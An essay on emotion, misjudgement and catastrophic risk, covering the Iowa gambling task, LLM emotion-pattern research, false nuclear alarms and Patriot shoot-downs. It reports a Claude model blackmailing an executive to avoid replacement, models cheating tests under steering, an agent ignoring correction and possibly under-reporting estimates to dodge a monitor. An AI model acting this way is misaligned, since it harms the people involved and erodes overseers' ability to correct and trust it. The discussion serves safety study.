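A simpler explanation of the patients' behaviour seems to be that they had trouble giving up decks that had looked good at first. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, describe the game as one in which players must overcome their early attraction to the high-paying decks. In the same study, they changed the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. According to Maia and McClelland, the patients then did about as well as healthy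 players. If the patients lacked a general warning signal, they should have done badly in both versions.

Bechara and colleagues answered that dropping a habit requires an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland pointed to direct connections between the damaged region and the striatum, a deeper part of the brain involved in selecting actions. These connections could carry a stop signal without it passing through the body. By this stage, the two sides agreed that people normally get a stop signal but disagreed about whether it has to be emotional.

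Neither side's theory explains how healthy people play. Chiu and colleagues re-examined the 2004 data and found that students who answered the original questions drew an average of 27 cards from deck B and only 14.4 from deck A. The decks lose the same amount overall, but B wins nine times in ten. Students with the longer questionnaire also preferred B, drawing 21.95 cards from it and 14.5 from A. A deck that usually wins seems to attract people even when its rare loss wipes out all the gains.

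### Reading the cards or weighing them?

Some of the patients could already say which decks were bad, so correcting their estimates would not have helped them. By the test for a misjudgement, their problem was in weighing the outcomes or acting on the result, so giving a machine whatever they lacked would not help it recognise a child.

Fellows's own review, *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (2007), supports this reading by describing the damage as a problem with value-based learning, which means learning what a choice is worth from what follows it. The Iowa group had considered similar explanations in 1994, which *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* recounts. The patients might have been too sensitive to reward, not sensitive enough to punishment, or indifferent to the future. The group then tried a version of the game with immediate penalties and delayed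 rewards. The patients still chose badly, which counts against a simple craving for reward and favours indifference to the future. Maia and McClelland objected that the original game doesn't test foresight, because each card's result appears at once.

The two kinds of failure are harder to separate than this suggests, though. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of such patients, reports that they seem to choose mostly on the basis of very recent results. Someone who judged deck B by its last card would think well of it nine times out of ten. A patient might therefore tell the researcher that deck B is bad while choosing cards based on a much more favorable estimate. If her belief is the estimate she acts on, it was wrong after all. The experiments can't rule this out because they recorded what patients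 said and chose, but not the estimates behind their choices.

### Fear, anger and ice

Emotions also change what people think is likely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 973 Americans, published as *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). They prompted some participants to feel afraid about the attacks and others to feel angry. Fear raised people's estimates of risk, and anger lowered them. Estimates differed in the same way between people who were already afraid and people who were already angry. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 per cent of that gap.

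Appraisal theory can explain the result. Fear goes with feeling uncertain and powerless, while anger goes with feeling sure of yourself and in control. People seem to carry those impressions over to the next thing they judge. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. But the researchers assigned the emotions at random, so the gap between the groups can't have come from one facing greater danger.

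An emotion improves an estimate only if it depends on the thing being estimated. Imagine a driver who feels alarm in 90 per cent of the scenes in which a child is about to step out, and in 10 per cent of the others. If the chance for children at kerbs in general is 0.0005, then when she feels alarmed Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{steps out} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0005 \times 0.9}{0.0005 \times 0.9 + 0.9995 \times 0.1} \approx 0.0045$$

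In the earlier example, a car should brake above 0.001, so this driver should brake too. Now suppose her alarm comes from a news report on the radio. She would feel it whatever the child was about to do, so the right figure is still 0.0005. If she mistakes her fear for a warning about the child, her estimate will be nine times too high. Something similar may happen in the card game, since *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports that disgust unrelated to the cards interferes with people's choices.

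Panic can also make someone respond badly to a danger they have judged correctly. Bechara and colleagues concede that patients without normal emotional reactions sometimes decide better than healthy people, and cite Damasio's book *Descartes' Error*, in which Damasio describes a patient who drove to the laboratory on an icy day. The driver ahead of him skidded, panicked, braked and slid into a ditch. The patient drove calmly over the same ice. Later he spent almost half an hour trying to choose between two dates for his next appointment. It is hard to tell from this one anecdote whether a self-driving car should have more or less of the emotional reactions he lacked.

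### The "afraid" pattern in Claude

So far we have assumed that current AI systems have no emotions. That is probably true of driving software. The question is harder for language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and representing a character's fear or jealousy helps them predict what the character will say next.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity and extracted a characteristic pattern for each word. In a large collection of other documents, each pattern was strongest in passages that clearly involved its emotion.

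A pattern like this might respond to frightening words rather than to danger. To check, the researchers wrote a message in which a user says he has taken some Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and asks for advice, and they varied only the dose. As the dose rose towards a life-threatening amount, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, just before the model began its answer. A larger number is no more emotional than a smaller one, so the model must have connected the dose with its meaning.

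That looks a lot like appraisal. So does another of Anthropic's examples, in which a user asks for comments on an attached contract but has attached nothing, and the "surprised" pattern rises sharply as the model detects that the contract is missing. Neither result shows that the pattern helps the model notice the problem. Researchers could test this by weakening the "afraid" pattern and checking whether the model starts to miss overdoses.

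*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Qwen models on a simpler task, sorting tweets into positive and negative. Removing eight emotion patterns from the models' internal activity lowered accuracy more than removing a matched set of random patterns did, by 2.39 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On a second set of texts, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, which were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These patterns may help a model read the mood of a text, but they seem to help only slightly, and reading a mood is a very different task from spotting a danger.

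### Desperate and calm

Anthropic's researchers also strengthened or weakened the patterns artificially, a technique they call steering, to see how the model's behaviour changed. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Anthropic says the released version rarely does this.

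Steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Goldenberg and Gross write that steering towards more desperation and less calm raised the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 per cent, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

The other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderately strengthening "angry" increased blackmail, but strengthening it a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost some hesitation. Removing everything that resembles emotion from a model might therefore make it less safe.

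Anthropic found a similar effect in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern grew after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. The model cheated more often when steered towards "desperate" and less often when steered towards "calm". In some runs steered towards "desperate", it cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

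Like the experiments on Damasio's patients, these experiments mostly concern what a model does with the facts. The email assistant had understood the emails, and there is no sign that steering it toward desperation made it misread who was having the affair. Steering may have changed how much weight it gave to avoiding replacement, or it may have changed an estimate, such as the chance that the executive would give in. Anthropic's blackmail rates don't distinguish between the two.

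*Sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that Anthropic demonstrated an effect on behaviour, but notes that the company used a single method of extracting the patterns and a single proprietary model of its own.

### Does that count as emotion?

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and says the results don't show whether the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think Anthropic still claims too much, even though they are willing to define emotion without requiring feelings or a body. They would even attribute emotions to a crowd if a shared threat narrowed its attention and sped up its decisions.

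They accept that the model evaluates situations in a way that partly resembles appraisal. But they think a consistent pattern for fear looks more like a concept of fear than like fear itself, because brain-imaging studies have not found a reliable signature for each human emotion, and activity varies between people and between occasions. Consistency seems to be the wrong thing to measure. In the Tylenol test, the wording stayed nearly the same, but the model's response changed when the danger did. In appraisal theory, that flexibility matters more than whether the response takes the same form each time.

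Goldenberg and Gross's other objection is better. In a person, fear temporarily changes how the mind works. They argue that nothing like this happens in Claude, because the network carries out the same fixed sequence of computations for every word, whatever patterns are active. In their view, the "desperate" pattern changes what the model writes just as any other context would. To persuade them, researchers would have to find lasting changes in attention, speed and the kinds of response the system produces.

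Anthropic's findings support part of this. Its researchers report that the patterns are mostly "local", meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current text and don't continuously track a mood. If Claude writes a story, the patterns follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's at the end. But a transformer uses its current internal activity to calculate how much attention to give each earlier word, so an "afraid" pattern could direct attention towards a threat even though the sequence of computations is fixed. Researchers could measure whether it does.

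Under the definition used here, Claude's patterns appraise situations and affect choice and action, but evidence that they affect attention is missing. This is still enough to cast doubt on the argument that machines are safe because they have no emotions. Hawkins was describing a machine modeled on the neocortex, which nobody would train to imitate desperate people. Today's leading systems learn from text that is full of desperate people, and one such system picked up a pattern that nobody designed and that makes blackmail more likely.

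### An alarm without the fear

A simple program can play the Iowa game very well by drawing eight cards from each deck and then always choosing the deck with the best average so far. It first chooses deck B, which has won $800, and immediately draws the $1,250 penalty. Deck B's average falls below zero, so the program switches to the good decks and stays there. If each deck repeats its first ten cards, the program finishes about $1,900 ahead. If each deck paid its average, Chiu and colleagues' figures imply that the students gained roughly $430 with the original questions and $680 with the longer questionnaire.

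The program has no bodily signals. It keeps a running average and acts on it, which the patients apparently found difficult. But the game is also much easier to assess than a street, because it shows the player every result immediately, in dollars.

On a street, the car needs a large penalty for harming someone and something that makes it cautious when its estimate may be wrong. It could use the questions from appraisal theory to decide when to be cautious. A program can check whether a scene differs from its training data, whether anyone could get hurt, and whether it could undo its next action.

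The Tempe crash suggests that such a trigger could be simple. Uber's software had already changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away and needed about 42 to stop. A human driver who kept changing her mind about what was in the road would feel uneasy and slow down. A rule that slowed the car after two changes of classification would have had the same effect. The rule would also slow the car for many harmless objects, but easing off the accelerator is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so a car could do it more often.

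Neither fear nor a rule like this helps when a person or system is wrong without suspecting it. A driver who mistakes a crouching child for a litter bin sees no reason to be afraid. A habit of driving slowly wherever children are likely to be would protect the child better than an emotion would.

Human alarm has a range that engineers will struggle to copy. It can respond to a smell of gas, a stranger's tone of voice or, in the case of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, a missile warning that didn't seem right. An engineered trigger responds only to the signals its designers gave it. General signals, such as disagreement between sensors or an irreversible action, should cover more situations than a list of dangerous objects, but nobody knows how close they could come to the human range.

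For an AI agent, the trigger also has to be something the agent's own reasoning can't change. If separate software had stopped any agent that put the chance of a real target above one in a thousand, it would have stopped Mythos 5, which first answered 5 per cent. But an agent that learned about the rule might start reporting lower numbers.

Anthropic suggests monitoring a model's internal emotion patterns. A jump in the "desperate" pattern could prompt a closer check of what the model is doing, even when its written reasoning looks calm. The company warns against training models to hide such signs, because the patterns might persist and the model might learn to conceal other things too. Monitoring would be most useful for catching an agent that is about to cheat, but it might miss one that calmly believes it is in a simulation.

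## When could a misjudgement become a catastrophe, and what contains it?

A misjudgement could become a catastrophe, killing thousands of people or more, if a system acted on it in a way that nobody could stop or undo. Most misjudgements do far less harm. The Uber car in Tempe could hit only what was in front of it, and afterwards Uber's engineers could study the data and change the software.

Four conditions can turn an error into a catastrophe. A system may have authority over irreversible actions, such as launching a missile. It may act too quickly for a person to check. Many copies of it may make the same error at once. People or other machines may mistake the error for a deliberate act and respond to it.

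One of these conditions alone is often harmless. A chess program moves faster than anyone can check, but its mistakes do no harm. A demolition crew can't undo an explosion, but it can spend all morning making sure the building is empty. The danger comes from combinations, such as when a system takes an irreversible action within seconds.

A regulator who looks only at the average failure rate will miss the added risk of running many copies of the same AI system. Suppose that AI systems run 1,000 electricity substations, and that each wrongly cuts the power on one day in 1,000. On average, one substation fails each day. If the errors are independent, ten or more will fail on the same day only about once in nine million days, so repair crews can cope. Now suppose that all the systems run the same software and misread the same rare signal, which reaches the whole grid on one day in 1,000. The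 average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 substations fail on the same day and the whole region loses power.

Military warning and air-defence systems are the best examples of these conditions because for decades they have combined irreversible actions with very short deadlines.

### A practice attack on the real screens

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way. Alarms went off at several US defence sites (UPI, 2019). A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

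NORAD's staff couldn't tell from the display that this was an exercise, because a realistic exercise looks like an attack. The error was caught because the satellites and radars that would have detected real launches also reported to other command centres by separate routes. They were working normally and detected nothing, while the NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. Officers elsewhere noticed the mismatch within a minute, and an emergency conference dismissed the threat in less than six. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter this explanation in a memo, which is in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

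Accounts of the response differ. According to another page by the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote that nobody ordered any extra alert for the nuclear forces, though fighters and the president's flying command post took off. Brown had better access to the facts, but he had a reason to sound reassuring.

He told Carter that the incident was encouraging overall because people and procedures had caught the error before it could spread. To prevent a repeat, the command banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

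On 6 June 1980, US warning computers produced a false warning of a missile attack, almost identical to one from three days earlier, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* lists worn-out computer chips among the causes of false warnings in those years. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, said that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

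### Too few missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the glare of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, and ground radar never detected any missiles. He later explained that he expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he didn't fully trust the new system.

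Bayes' rule shows why this was good reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the satellites raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and that a real attack comes on one night in 100,000. Then 99 per cent of alarms are false before anyone looks at the details. If only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, whereas false alarms usually show just a few, the odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{false alarm})} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.01}{0.001 \times 1} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

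Petrov needed general knowledge about how wars start to judge that his alarm was false. His argument would not have worked for the Americans in 1979, because the training tape showed a massive raid, which is what he thought a real attack would look like. They needed the separate sensors to recognise the error.

A machine could do Petrov's calculation if its designers gave it a realistic error rate for the satellites and a model of how an enemy would attack. A machine that took each satellite report at face value would have reported an attack. That report would not necessarily have started a war, because Petrov had no authority to launch anything and his superiors would still have had to believe it.

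### The aircraft that Patriot shot down

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar and computers to identify incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several reasons. The classification rules were very broad because they were meant to cover all the anti-radiation missiles in the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The aircraft also did not answer Patriot's electronic "friend or foe" signal, most likely because its power supply had failed without warning the crew. Patriot could not try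 a second kind of signal because nobody had loaded the codes.

The soldiers at the controls could have stopped this. They had about a minute to decide, but they had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. Waiting longer would probably have prevented two deaths, whereas in Tempe, waiting one second to check the hazard made a death more likely. But if the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed the soldiers.

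After this, commanders put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that Patriot could track a target but not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on the problem after the war, explains how this failed. Radar interference caused the software to track a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

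The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the war and nine engagements of enemy missiles. Patriot's two mistakes amount to a low error rate per flight, about one in 20,000. But because enemy missiles were so rare, the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The Board noted that with about 60 batteries watching those flights, there were millions of opportunities for even a very unlikely error to occur.

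In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired on it.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

The fourth condition, in which others treat an error as intentional, is hard to study because real cases are rare and dangerous. So researchers have tried simulations with language models.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model lead eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models ten times each in three scenarios. In the scenario that began peacefully, nuclear actions made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and 7 per cent of those of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took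 no nuclear actions. These models are long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced its plan. Both sides then acted at the same time, and their actions didn't have to match their announcements. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The models had eight kinds of concession available and never chose any of them.

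Payne also built accidents into the game. Between 5 and 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions randomly became more drastic than the player intended, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice through such an accident. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

The models also misjudged each other when there was no accident. GPT-5.2 tended to make threats and then hold back, so its opponents came to predict restraint, but it attacked when a deadline approached. Gemini at one point wrote that these empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

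These studies are weak evidence about how such models would behave in a real crisis. Payne's game rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory and enough territory won the game. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and very willing to take risks. A model that used nuclear weapons may just have been playing its part well. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences, but a model trained on accounts of many war games might recognise one anyway. Neither study put people through the same game, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. He also points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

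Much of the escalation also has little to do with misjudgement, since a model can assess a crisis correctly and still give too little weight to avoiding nuclear war. The more useful result is that a model's behaviour depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

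### Can't we just fix the mistakes?

One good reason to worry less about misjudgements than about wrong goals is that a system that is merely mistaken doesn't resist correction. A car that mistakes a child for a litter bin has no goal that would lead it to stop engineers from fixing it, unlike the coffee robot, which might disable the person with the off switch. Engineers can find the error, correct it in every copy and test the result, so each accident should make the next one less likely.

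People can learn from most misjudgements after they happen. This includes some that could have been catastrophic but were near misses. After a false alarm in 1979 that did not lead to war, NORAD kept its test computer separate from the live warning system.

But the objection holds only if somebody can still correct the system after its first serious error. Suppose a system has 20 hidden faults, and engineers fix each one after it causes an accident. If each accident kills one person, 20 people die and the system ends up safe. If one of the faults would instead start a nuclear war, being able to fix the other 19 does little to limit the harm.

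Near misses only help people fix the faults they reveal. False warnings occurred again in June 1980, despite what people had learned in 1979. If each false alarm had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a launch, and nobody learned anything that lowered it, a launch would be about as likely as not after 69 alarms, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. People do learn, so the real risk should grow more slowly, but a new kind of fault could still do harm before anyone has learned from it.

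People also have to act on what they find. In 1992, after reports of near misses in the Gulf War the year before, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. Nothing about the machine prevented correction, but the Army resisted it for 11 years and reduced its crews' training and experience. After the shoot-downs of 2003, one of the investigators told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

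A system can ignore a correction without having a survival instinct. In the British tests, Mythos 5 continued its attacks after AISI told it that its targets were real.

### How unsure is unsure enough?

A fallback is the natural safeguard for irreversible actions, but engineers have to decide how much doubt should trigger it. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for setting that threshold from data, and it works even when the system's own confidence is badly calibrated.

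Suppose that a car's designers want it to miss no more than 1 per cent of children. They collect 1,000 pictures of children from the streets where it will drive, none of which the software has trained on. For each picture, they note the probability *p* that the software gives to "child" and calculate a score of 1 − *p*. A high score means that the software nearly overlooked the child. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one in position

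$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 1{,}001 \times 0.99 \rceil = \lceil 990.99 \rceil = 991$$

Here *n* is the number of pictures, *α* is the share of children the car may miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 991st smallest score becomes the threshold. If that score is 0.98, the car slows down for anything that scores 0.98 or less, which means anything with at least a 2 per cent chance of being a child. The software gave the crouching child in the green raincoat a 2.5 per cent chance, so the car would slow down for her even though the software classified her as probably a bin.

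This works because a new child from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when her score is ranked with the original 1,000 from lowest to highest. The car misses her only if her score is higher than the 991st of the original scores, which puts her in one of the last ten places. The chance of that is 10 in 1,001, or just under 1 per cent. The calculation does not assume that a stated 2 per cent really means 2 per cent.

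The guarantee holds only on average across all children. If fewer than one child in 100 uses a wheelchair, the car could detect none of the children who do and still meet its target.

The guarantee also lapses under distribution shift. Suppose the designers took their pictures in summer. In January a tenth of the children wear padded snowsuits, and half of those score above the threshold. The share of children that the car misses is now

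$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059$$

or almost six times the target. The new child is no longer equally likely to land in any place in the order, because a child in a snowsuit tends to land near the end. Nothing in the method warns the designers of this. The threshold is still 0.98, and the paperwork still promises 1 per cent. New pictures from January would restore the guarantee, but somebody has to realise that they are necessary.

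Catastrophes are even harder to calibrate for. With *n* cases, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in *n* + 1, so a target of one in a million requires about a million cases. No country has a record of even one mass nuclear attack to calibrate on. Engineers could use the many records of quiet nights to limit false alarms on similar nights, but the nights of the training tape and the sunlit clouds were unlike those.

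### People, copies and planted faults

When a system acts too quickly for anyone to check, designers often require a person to confirm its decision. This works if the person has enough time and some evidence from outside the system. The Americans had both in 1979, but the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had only a minute to decide and a symbol on a screen to go by.

Hawley doubts that people can reliably watch a machine that is nearly always right, stay alert for hours, and then overrule it within seconds. In his experience, a badly trained crew turns a supervised system into "a de facto fully automated system". The operator in the Uber car had much the same job. If there is no time for a real check, slowing the machine down or not letting it take the irreversible action would be more honest than adding a person who can only press "yes".

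Releasing a system in stages limits the damage that copies can do. Suppose an electricity company first puts its software in ten substations. If the copies' errors are independent, 300 days without a failure count as 3,000 trials. By the rule of three, the company can then be 95 per cent confident that each copy fails on fewer than one day in 1,000.

Staging works much less well for the shared error, in which every copy misreads a signal that arrives on one day in 1,000. All ten substations would fail on the same day, so the company would learn no more from running ten than from running one. There is about a 74 per cent chance that the signal doesn't arrive during the 300 days, and the company would then probably install the fault everywhere. If the signal does arrive in that time, staging still helps because only ten substations fail.

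Using different kinds of systems protects against shared errors more directly. Suppose two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and a country responds only if both agree. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one night in a million. But if a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a cause that fools both, both will be wrong on about one night in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Two language models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so using both doesn't guarantee independent errors. In 1979, the alarm was checked against satellites and radars that didn't depend on the training tape.

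The choice of fallback also matters when other people might react to an error. Getting bombers off the ground seems cautious because it protects them from an incoming attack, but to the other side it may look like the start of an attack. Brown stressed that the 1979 false alarm had stayed within the command system and never activated the nuclear forces, which left the Soviet Union much less to misread.

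Hole proposes that experts cause failures on purpose to learn beforehand how people and machines together will respond to errors. Natural failures of his question-answering tools would be too rare to teach people much. The experts would write down what they expect to happen, then corrupt a tool's data or ask it malicious questions, and see whether they were right. He wants them to do this in the live system because tools behave differently in isolation.

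Planting a wrong answer in a tool that recommends drugs seems sensible as long as no patient acts on it. Planting a fake attack in a missile-warning system is alarming, because an imaginary attack in the live system caused the false alarm of 1979. NORAD's remedy was to warn everybody before connecting the test computer. That is much safer, but people who know an alarm is fake don't show how they would react to a real one. Planted faults are best suited to systems where engineers can disconnect the irreversible action and leave everything else running.

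### The price of caution

Each of these safeguards makes a system slower or less useful, and some create new dangers. Suppose the car passes 200 bins, hydrants and other small objects for every child, and its threshold of 2 per cent wrongly flags one in 20 of them. It will slow down for ten objects for every child it slows down for. If its designers want it to miss only one child in 1,000, they might have to flag a quarter of the objects, and it would slow down for 50. Passengers would complain, and drivers behind might run into it. Its makers would be tempted to weaken the safeguard, much as Uber delayed its emergency braking because of false alarms.

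A person who has to confirm many warnings will stop reading them carefully. If two detectors must agree before a system acts, the system will miss a real danger whenever either detector misses it. If each detector independently misses 1 per cent of attacks, the system will miss about 2 per cent.

People could die if Patriot fired by mistake or if it failed to stop a missile. Its batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There was often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile landed, so Hawley thinks the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft. In 1991, one Iraqi missile that a Patriot battery failed to intercept had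 killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, so letting even one through could have killed many more people than the two mistaken shoot-downs did. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, but the Air Force couldn't have known that when it made the rule.
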